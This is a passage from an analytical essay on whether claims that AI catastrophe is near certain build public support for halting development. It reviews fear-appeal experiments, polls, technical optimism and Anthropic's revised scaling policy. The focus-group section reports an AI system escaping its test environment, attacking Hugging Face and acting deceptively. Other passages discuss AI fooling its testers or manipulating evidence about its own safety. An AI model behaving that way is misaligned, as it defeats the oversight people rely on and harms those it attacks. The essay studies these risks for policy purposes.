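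Another reader of the essay raised a problem that affects all such estimates. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, which requires a baseline. For asteroids, the natural baseline is the risk if nobody does anything. That doesn't work for AI, because the danger comes from what people build, so there would be none if they did nothing. Companies also work on making AI controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions, so no clear line separates ordinary development from extra safety measures. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless for policy, which goes too far. But a government deciding on a halt does need to estimate how much the halt would reduce the chance that somebody builds superintelligence, and the claim that catastrophe is near certain doesn't include that estimate.

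## How the public responds to warnings of extinction

Someone who believes AI catastrophe is nearly certain has a stronger reason to support a halt than someone who puts the risk at 10%. But a warning of near-certain death may not win that support, because frightened people sometimes stop listening or decide that nothing can be done. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about smoking, disease and road accidents. In the last few years, a handful of researchers have run similar experiments with warnings about AI.

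### How fear appeals work

A fear appeal is a message meant to change people's behavior by describing a danger to them. The best-known account of when fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to the model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). People who are confident enough of both act on the danger. People who feel more threatened than capable manage their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

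A smoker who believes that quitting would help, and that she can quit, can act on a warning about lung cancer. If she thinks the damage is already done, the quickest way to relieve her fear is to stop reading about it. This problem is harder to overcome with warnings about superintelligence, because nobody can remove the danger by changing their own habits. A citizen can vote or write to a representative, but the effect depends on millions of other people and on foreign governments. Unlike fatalism, the near-certainty claim leaves room for response efficacy, the belief that a recommended action would work, because the claim is conditional on AI development continuing. On Witte's model, two people who accept the same estimate of the danger could therefore react in opposite ways, depending on what they think a halt would achieve.

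*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people what would help. But messages without that advice still worked on average, and the paper found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. These results count against the strongest reading of Witte's model, in which fear achieves nothing or does harm unless people believe they can act against the threat.

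In *Threatening Communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reached a result closer to Witte's. They kept only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did afterwards. In that much smaller set, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Both results may be right if fear alone can change what people say they think but not what they do. We can learn little from either analysis about dangers that only governments can remove, because most of the underlying experiments recommended something a person could do alone.

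### Frightening and hopeful articles about AI

A master's student at Oxford ran the most direct test of fear and hope in warnings about AI, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

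The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article. Participants rated the existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% answered 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. The share of fear article readers who answered 1 was a third of the control group's. If the article had provoked widespread denial, more people should have chosen 1. However, readers found the fear article less credible than the hopeful one, which limited its effect.

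The student also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hope works better than fear at raising support for regulation. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment was unlikely to detect differences much smaller than 0.23 standard deviations.

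Readers of the hope article found it more credible and thought regulation would be more effective, which seems to explain at least part of its success. Frightened readers also supported regulation more. This fits Witte's model fairly well. But the student measured people's belief that regulation works rather than assigning it at random, so people who already liked regulation may have been more willing to say it works.

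The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on certain AI development. It increased support, while the hope article reduced it. Other researchers have tested a similar suspicion, that the promise of a technical fix weakens support for restrictions. The student used only one article for each emotion and warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so its results are best treated as suggestions for a larger experiment.

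In other studies too, almost any warning raised concern for a short time. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and stories about an individual victim raised it more than stories that gave statistics. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a warning can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for, so simple before-and-after comparisons overstate the change.

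### An audience for the near-certainty claim

The closest thing to a test of the full argument took place at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

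For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose one of seven ranges, the highest of which was "Above 95% (near certain)". The question is therefore much closer than those in most polls to the conditional claim that Yudkowsky and Soares make. After the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. At least half of the respondents therefore put the risk at 80% or lower after hearing the case for near certainty from one of its main advocates.

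Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, though two people are too few to show a trend. Confidence also rose, with the largest increase among newcomers.

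The results warrant caution, partly because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and half already put the risk at 40–60% or higher. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question that did not assume unimpeded companies was 5%. The study had no control group, respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. The audience survey had no question about a halt. It included one on whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, but 93% had agreed before the talk, which left little room for change.

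### Extinction compared with nearer harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants in the treatment groups saw five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. The control group saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

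Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. There was little sign that the headlines distracted people from AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

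This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about other risks. It is weaker evidence about politics, because people can rate every risk as very worrying, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space on the front page.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aimed to measure something closer to competition for attention. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly drawn messages and asked for the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose,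 so they can't rate everything highly.

Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk ranked last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. But the ranking only compares the messages with each other, so all six themes might be effective, or none. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether an extinction message makes people more or less willing to act than no message. Each theme had three messages, so a single weak one can also lower the average, which they acknowledge happened with mental health.

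They offer three explanations for why extinction messages perform poorly: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They expect most of the public to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" for the first of these reasons. They draw all three explanations from research on other subjects and say they have no direct experimental evidence that the same mechanisms apply to AI.

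Research on other risks suggests that the third explanation is incomplete. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people used an AI system to write a story about their own lives after a cut to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made the two risks feel closer by almost the same amount, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for the relevant policies rose by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. So even if campaigners made an AI takeover feel as personal as losing a job, the gain in support would be hard to predict.

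Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, then using the resulting pressure to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that might also reduce catastrophic risk. They compare this to the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy, but admit that progress might stop at measures such as age limits for chatbots. People who accept that catastrophe is near certain have a further reason to doubt the strategy. Audits help when developers know how to correct the faults that are found, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers of superintelligence would not know how. The campaign could win every measure it sought and still leave companies free to build superintelligence.

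### When the danger has an example

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested how to lead listeners from present harms to future ones. Conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

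For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a July incident in which an OpenAI system escaped its closed test environment, attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that a real example made later dangers believable when expert authority had not. Engagious also admitted in the script that the subject sounded like science fiction, and participants compared it to *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

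The finding is plausible and would help explain why abstract extinction messages did badly in October 2025. But Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, and it doesn't report the number of participants or name a sponsor. Focus groups are also generally too small to measure the size of an effect. They are better at showing how people reason, and some participants in these groups reasoned about response efficacy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey new rules or that the government could enforce them, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States accepted, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

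In the first round, participants had supported all six proposed policies, including government testing, a "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. People can therefore support ordinary regulation without believing in catastrophe. None of the six policies was a halt, so it remains unclear whether people would need that belief to support something more drastic.

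### What polls find

Americans are worried about AI, but how worried they seem depends on the question. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% are concerned that future AI may threaten human survival. In an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% see a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. More see a high risk of many jobs disappearing (65%) and of AI hacking secure computers (73%). The two extinction figures are compatible, since even a small risk of extinction can worry people.

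A third kind of question is about probability. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of adults think advanced AI developed without proper safeguards is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity", where "likely" means a chance of at least 61%. Like the near-certainty claim, the question is conditional, but its threshold is far below near certainty, and significant harm could be much less than extinction. The result also calls for caution because the institute campaigns for a prohibition. The study *P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that most people in the United States disagree with the most extreme fears, such as the idea that AI will take over the world, and hold more optimistic views.

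Slowing AI development has broad support. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October 2026, in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing "too fast", 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

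CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in its poll want to slow AI development but not stop it. *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, published by El Balad, reports that when Quinnipiac asked about the development of powerful AI, 30% of respondents wanted to pause it until its safety can be assessed, 47% wanted to slow it down for the same purpose, 14% wanted to keep the present pace and 5% wanted to speed it up. Campaigners could accurately cite these results as 77% support for slowing or pausing AI, while their opponents could point out that 66% chose something other than a pause.

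Some results suggest much more support for a ban. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. However, it is easier to oppose what companies do than to support a government ban, which would also need enforcement. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that over two-thirds of voters agree with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until guardrails are in place and to ban superintelligence. The proposal combines two policies, so a voter who supports only the pause has no obvious way to answer.

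Proposals to ban superintelligence also differ in how long the ban would last. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. The public statement it covers asks for less, a prohibition that could end once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Academic surveys can also blur the differences between bans. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for banning advanced AI by averaging three items. One is "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and the others concern very large data centres and sentient machines. A high average could therefore reflect a dislike of sentient machines as well as a fear of superintelligence.

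The AI Policy Institute, which conducts research and polling on advanced AI, showed how strongly the alternatives affect the answer. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), and made them choose between pairs of policies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* gives these results:

| Options | Chose the first | Chose the second |
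|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Most voters would accept a temporary ban if the only alternative were no rules, but few prefer a ban when they can have safety standards. Whether that counts against a halt depends on the standards. If the law required developers to prove that they could control a superintelligence before building one, the standard would work as a halt until someone could prove it. None of the options in the table describes a standard that strict, so the poll doesn't show whether voters would still prefer it once they understood its effect.

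### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating belief, concern, policy support and willingness to act as one thing. Without contradicting themselves, a person could put the chance of extinction at 5%, tell a pollster that this concerns them, prefer safety standards to a ban, and focus their political efforts on housing costs. They would be among the 73% who are concerned and the 66% who prefer standards, and would probably tell Trippenbach and colleagues that a message about jobs is more likely to make them act.

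In the experiments, perceived risk and support for regulation did not always go together. In the Oxford study, the fear article raised perceived risk the most but produced no more support for regulation than the hopeful one. Engagious found support for regulation among people who didn't expect a catastrophe. Public concern has not made AI a top priority, either. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

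Researchers have measured willingness to act less than any other outcome, though it matters most to a campaign. Participants in the Oxford study reported slightly stronger intentions to read more or start a conversation about the risks after reading the fear and hope articles. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their outcomes, but their article concentrates on people's beliefs about what AI can do, how likely that is and how serious it would be. Intentions stated minutes after reading an article are a poor guide to what people will do months later.

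Averages can also hide the people a campaign most needs. A message that persuaded 5% of people to volunteer every week and left the rest unmoved would rank low in popularity, but few political movements recruit close to 5% of the population. The rise from 2% to 9% in the share of people calling existential risk extremely high might represent such a group, but nobody followed up to see whether they did anything.

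### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to hear that catastrophe is near certain and others to hear that it is possible. The Oxford articles described what AI could do. Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with other subjects, and the Harvard audience heard the case for near certainty with no second audience for comparison. So these studies provide no good evidence for the prediction that most people will dismiss the starkest version of the message, or for Soares's advice against softening it.

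Existing theory doesn't settle whether claims of near certainty increase support for a halt either. Such claims make the threat seem greater, which usually makes a warning more persuasive, but they may also seem less credible, as the fear article did. If listeners hear "we will all die" and miss the condition attached, they may also doubt that a halt would work. The overall effect depends on which of these is strongest, and that could differ between newcomers and people who already know the arguments.

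A better experiment would use four groups. Two would read that building superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and two that it almost certainly would. In each pair, one group would also read how governments could enforce a halt. The researchers would measure belief in the danger, response efficacy and policy support separately. They would then offer participants a real chance to act, such as writing to a representative, and contact them again a few weeks later. If Witte is right, explaining how to enforce a halt should help the near-certainty message much more than the milder one. Without that explanation, the near-certainty message may do worse than the milder one.

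The experiment would have to be large, because the effects of two warnings are likely to differ less than the effects of a warning and no warning. Researchers would need about 12,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in how much the account of a halt adds to each message's effect. That is somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments.

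## Whether remaining technical hopes lead people to resist the conclusion

Residual technical hope is the belief that some technical advance, such as a solution to alignment, will make superintelligence safe in time. A person with this hope can accept nearly every step of the argument for AI catastrophe and still oppose a halt. People easily confuse two questions about the hope: whether the evidence justifies it, and whether people hold it because they dislike the alternative, which is to let governments forbid a technology that might cure diseases and make fortunes.

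A patient who can't face her diagnosis may put her faith in a new drug, and the drug may still work. A belief can comfort people and still be true, but the comfort is a reason to check whether they accept weaker evidence for it than they would for an unwelcome one.

Technical hope leads people to resist a halt only when they expect alignment research to succeed before superintelligence arrives. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away. Someone who expects the research to take five years sees no need for a halt, but someone who expects it to take thirty has a strong reason to want a halt of at least twenty years.

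Hope that governments and companies will stop AI development is separate from technical hope, and people can have either without the other. One reader of *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, Demaree's 2021 thought experiment, said that if he were convinced any AI would destroy the world, he would want governments to dismantle supercomputers, shut the major chip factories and confiscate every games console, even though he disliked tyrannical policies. But he saw no way that governments would coordinate on this, and concluded that if alignment was impossible, "we might just be doomed". By contrast, Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI (2024), announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on.

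If a survey only asks whether people support a halt, this reader might say no because he thinks a halt couldn't work, while someone else might say no because they think alignment is nearly solved. The survey would count both as opponents.

### Replies to the claim of futility

Demaree had asked his readers to assume that alignment research was nowhere near success, but several questioned the assumption. One pointed out that problems nobody knows how to solve always look impossible. Lord Kelvin, the nineteenth-century physicist, declared that the influence of living things on matter was infinitely beyond any scientific inquiry so far attempted. He didn't know how to study it, but later biologists did. The reader suspected that the key to alignment would be something simple that everyone had overlooked.

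The Kelvin example shows that an expert's bafflement is weak evidence that a problem is insoluble. But a list of seemingly impossible problems that were later solved leaves out the ones that weren't. Biologists working on Kelvin's problem also had no deadline, and their failures killed nobody. Yudkowsky grants that a textbook from the future might make alignment easy, so he and this reader could agree that the answer is simple and still disagree about whether anyone will find it in time.

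The same reader said that ten years earlier he would have put the chance of SpaceX building its Starship rocket at about 2%. Demaree objected that engineers already knew such a rocket could work in theory, and he wondered whether solving alignment was more like seeing a proof of P = NP this year. P = NP is the conjecture that whenever a computer can check an answer quickly, it can also find one quickly, and most computer scientists believe it is false. Alignment is harder than the rocket was, because nobody has an agreed theory of how an aligned superintelligence would work, but even Yudkowsky thinks it is possible in principle, so the comparison with P = NP overstates the difficulty.

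A better argument for hope is that people had hardly tried. According to the same reader, civilisation had spent far more effort studying asphalt than alignment. If so, the lack of progress was only weak evidence that no solution could be found. For example, someone might start with a 50% chance that a findable solution exists, and think that each serious research programme would have a 30% chance of finding it if it does. One failed programme should lower their 50% estimate only to 41%, but ten independent failures should lower it to about 3%. The argument was therefore stronger in 2021 than it would be after many more failed attempts, and people who disagree about it may be disagreeing about which past work counts as a serious attempt.

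Yudkowsky had said that survival required a "miracle", meaning a surprising good development that violated his model of the problem. Demaree had then contrasted two possibilities, that current efforts were doomed or that they were likely to work. Another reply called this a false dichotomy, because alignment research might need no miracle and still fail for ordinary reasons, as civilisation has failed to prevent many disasters when doing so was well within its power.

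This reply matters more for policy than the Kelvin example. Suppose research has a 40% chance of making superintelligence safe in time. That would be far more hopeful than Yudkowsky's view, and it would give a researcher good reason to keep working. But it would also leave a 60% chance of catastrophe, well above the single builder's 9% threshold for refusing to build, so the hope could be reasonable and still be too small to justify going ahead.

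Some readers were more concerned with what pessimism does to people. One warned that believing in impending doom is terrible for your mental health and leads to bad decisions, and that thinking a problem is harder than it is can stop you from finding creative solutions. Another disagreed about mental health, saying that he had put the chance of AI doom above 50% for several years and felt fine, and that people who lose their belief in heaven usually cope. He also thought that seeing belief in doom as bad for your mental health could itself encourage motivated reasoning. This is a narrower version of the psychological claim, and a comment thread is only suggestive evidence for it.

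### Planning around a convenient improbability

Much of Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity", though it is best known for its despair, is advice about how to hope without deceiving yourself. He worried about people who reason that if some favourable assumption is false, everyone will die anyway, so they may as well plan as if it were true. They might assume that alignment will be easy, then that the leading company will behave responsibly, then that governments will step in at the right moment. If each assumption has a 10% chance of being true and they are independent, the plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting the real world. Whoever follows it will miss chances to help in the much likelier case that at least one assumption is false.

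He suggested that people aim instead for "dignity", measured by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 therefore counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%. This measure is meant to keep people working when the chance of success is so low that doubling it seems to make no difference.

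The measure works well for steady progress but badly for gambles. If one plan gives a 0.5% chance of survival and another will turn out, with equal probability, to give either 0.1% or 1%, the second gives the better chance overall, at 0.55%. But its average log odds equal those of a 0.32% chance, so someone who maximised average dignity would choose the first plan, which is more likely to end in extinction.

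Ladish (2022) replied to Yudkowsky within days in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepting the grim odds but rejecting the attitude. He borrowed a rule from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs"), and play as if one of them will come. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a name that wouldn't make people think of terminal illness. A leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing Yudkowsky constantly say every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Ladish thought hope was a useful motive and that people could keep it while looking honestly at the odds.

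This may not avoid the mistake Yudkowsky was warning about. Ladish said he was not telling people to bet on one unlikely scheme, and admitted that he didn't know of any outs. He defended working on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts seem unlikely to work out. One commenter objected that card players know what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI development could go well, so a person who plays to the only out they can see may ruin several they haven't noticed. The commenter added that plans that do enormous damage are much easier to think of than plans that solve the problem, so a few people who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh many who drew the right one. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make about one convenient assumption before doing so becomes a bad idea.

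An optimist can answer more directly that Yudkowsky's warning applies only to things that really are improbable. Someone who has looked at the evidence and puts the chance of solving alignment at 50% isn't relying on a convenient improbability. To change that person's mind, you would have to show that 50% is too high.

Even a pessimist can sometimes work as if alignment were solvable. This assumption does harm only if someone also relies on it when deciding whether to build a superintelligence. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, hard but solvable, or impossible. Research makes a difference only in the second case, so researchers should concentrate on it even though it is probably not the true one. A company deciding whether to build has to consider all three. Even if research always succeeds when success is possible, there is still a one-in-three chance that alignment is impossible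 and building is fatal, unless the company can find out beforehand which case is true.

### Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic case

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has publicly reasoned in much this way. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) declined to take a strong position on how hard alignment would be, and described what the company would do in three kinds of scenario.

| Scenario | Assumption about safety | What Anthropic said it would do |
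|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and help policymakers with other risks |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused work can prevent it | Identify the dangers and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable | Gather evidence, sound the alarm and help direct efforts towards preventing dangerous AI |

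Anthropic mentioned halting AI progress in a "near-pessimistic" case while the world worked on safety research. It expected its own research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios, which is why the researcher concentrates on them. It also said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

So Anthropic, a company built on hope for technical solutions, had said in advance what would follow if that hope failed. The failure is hard to notice, because if a system can fool its testers, the safety techniques will seem to have worked. Anthropic expected the failure of its techniques to be a key sign that the problem was insoluble, but it also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed.

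The company also hoped that AI would help solve the problem. It argued that alignment methods that make models more honest also make them better assistants for alignment research. AI assistants could try far more ideas than human researchers, which might speed up progress. Critics say the companies are admitting that the problem is too hard for people to solve in time, and then entrusting it to a method nobody has shown to be reliable.

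Much depends on whether people can check an AI's work. Researchers don't have to trust an AI that proposes a training method if they can measure whether the method reduces a known fault. But they may have no independent way to test an AI's report that a system cleverer than its overseers has good intentions. Anthropic made a similar point with chess, where a novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Success on problems with measurable answers would therefore be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the same assistants can be trusted with the problems that matter most to Yudkowsky.

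### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first issued in September 2023, turned part of this thinking into a commitment. It tied each level of dangerous capability to required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

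Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons. First, it had found the capability levels much harder to identify than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were already available. Second, government action on safety had moved slowly, as politicians gave priority to competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

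Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced systems. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

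Critics can object that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause while competitors were racing, which is when such a promise matters most. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, predicts that some people will be upset to lose commitments they thought were binding. It also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That fairly answers the charge that the company broke an unconditional promise, but people who relied on the promise had little protection if the company could release itself whenever keeping it became difficult.

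The competitive argument also depends on how dangerous the next system is. It is plausible when the risk is moderate and a careful developer can improve the outcome. If superintelligence is almost certain to be fatal no matter who builds it, all a careful company gains by staying in the race is whatever influence it has over the others. Anthropic said it feared a situation in which a careful developer paused alone while others pushed ahead, but that this had not yet happened.

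Anthropic retained some commitments that depend on its competitors, promising to follow its industry-wide recommendations if it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2 April 2026) still has an appendix for these commitments. Such promises can help in an assurance game if others believe them and can check that everyone complies. The new policy also does not prevent Anthropic from pausing voluntarily, as it and OpenAI briefly did with some of their work later in 2026.

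The case is less useful than it first appears for judging whether technical hope makes people resist a halt. Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because of doubts about measurement and about other people's willingness to act; it did not cite progress on alignment. It wrote that it could not on its own guarantee the safety of AI able to do the work of large research teams, and warned that by then AI systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety and might be able to manipulate it. By its own account, Anthropic had lost hope in collective action, though a company with large revenues at stake also has motives it may not state.

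The change also exposes a weakness in the 2023 plan. Anthropic had meant to warn others if the evidence pointed to danger. Three years later it reported that the evidence was uncertain and gave it only a weak case for asking others to act. If tests can't show clearly whether a model has become dangerous, a company that waits for clear evidence before warning others may never warn them.

### What climate research suggests

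Researchers need experiments to find out whether people hold on to technical hope because they dislike the alternative, since public statements can't show this. The closest experiments are mostly about climate change.

In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) studied how people respond when a warning threatens their belief that the world is just, meaning that people generally get what they deserve. In the first experiment, 97 students read articles that gave the same facts about global warming but ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students with a stronger belief in a just world were more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences designed to make them think of the world as either just or unjust, then watched frightening climate videos. Those prompted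 to think of the world as just became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

An AI that kills everybody, including children and people who have never used a computer, would be about as unjust as an event can be, so the near-certainty claim might provoke the same reaction. But both of Feinberg and Willer's samples were small, and the much larger review of fear appeals by Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. Feinberg and Willer also measured doubt about the danger, whereas someone with remaining technical hope may accept that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and doubt only that it will be unaligned.

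Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether people reject a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. They gave Americans a scientific statement about rising temperatures, paired with either government regulation or a free-market response. Among Republicans, 55% agreed with the forecast when the remedy was market-based, and only 22% when it was regulation. The remedy made no such difference among Democrats. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control played down how common violent burglaries were when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

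This is the more worrying result for advocates of a halt, since few remedies involve more regulation than stopping a line of research worldwide. If solution aversion works the same way here, some listeners will lower their estimate of the danger when they hear the speaker's proposed remedy, and faith in a technical fix would give them a respectable way to do so. But a proposed remedy may also tell people something about the speaker. If you distrust politicians who favour regulation, and a climate forecast comes with a call for regulation, you may reasonably suspect that the source has an agenda. That suspicion may be mistaken, but it need not be wishful thinking.

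Neither of these studies tested whether a promised fix weakens support for restrictions among people who accept the danger. Climate researchers have studied this directly, because many worry that the prospect of removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting sunlight away from the Earth will make people less willing to cut emissions. Their results are mixed.

Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) gave 984 American adults information about different ways of removing carbon dioxide. Reading about removal in general made climate change seem less threatening, as did reading about machines that capture the gas from the air or about burning plants for energy and burying the carbon. People who felt less threatened tended to be less supportive of policies to cut emissions, particularly if they were conservative. Reading about planting trees had no such effect. In some cases the information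 also raised support in other ways, which partly offset the drop.

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found the opposite for aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. They gave more than 650 people a chance to spend real money on offsetting carbon emissions. People who had learned about the spraying spent more than those who hadn't, apparently because the technique alarmed them. Whether a fix weakens support for restrictions may therefore depend on how frightening it is. People might be reassured to hear that engineers are making AI safer, but alarmed to hear that one powerful AI will supervise another.

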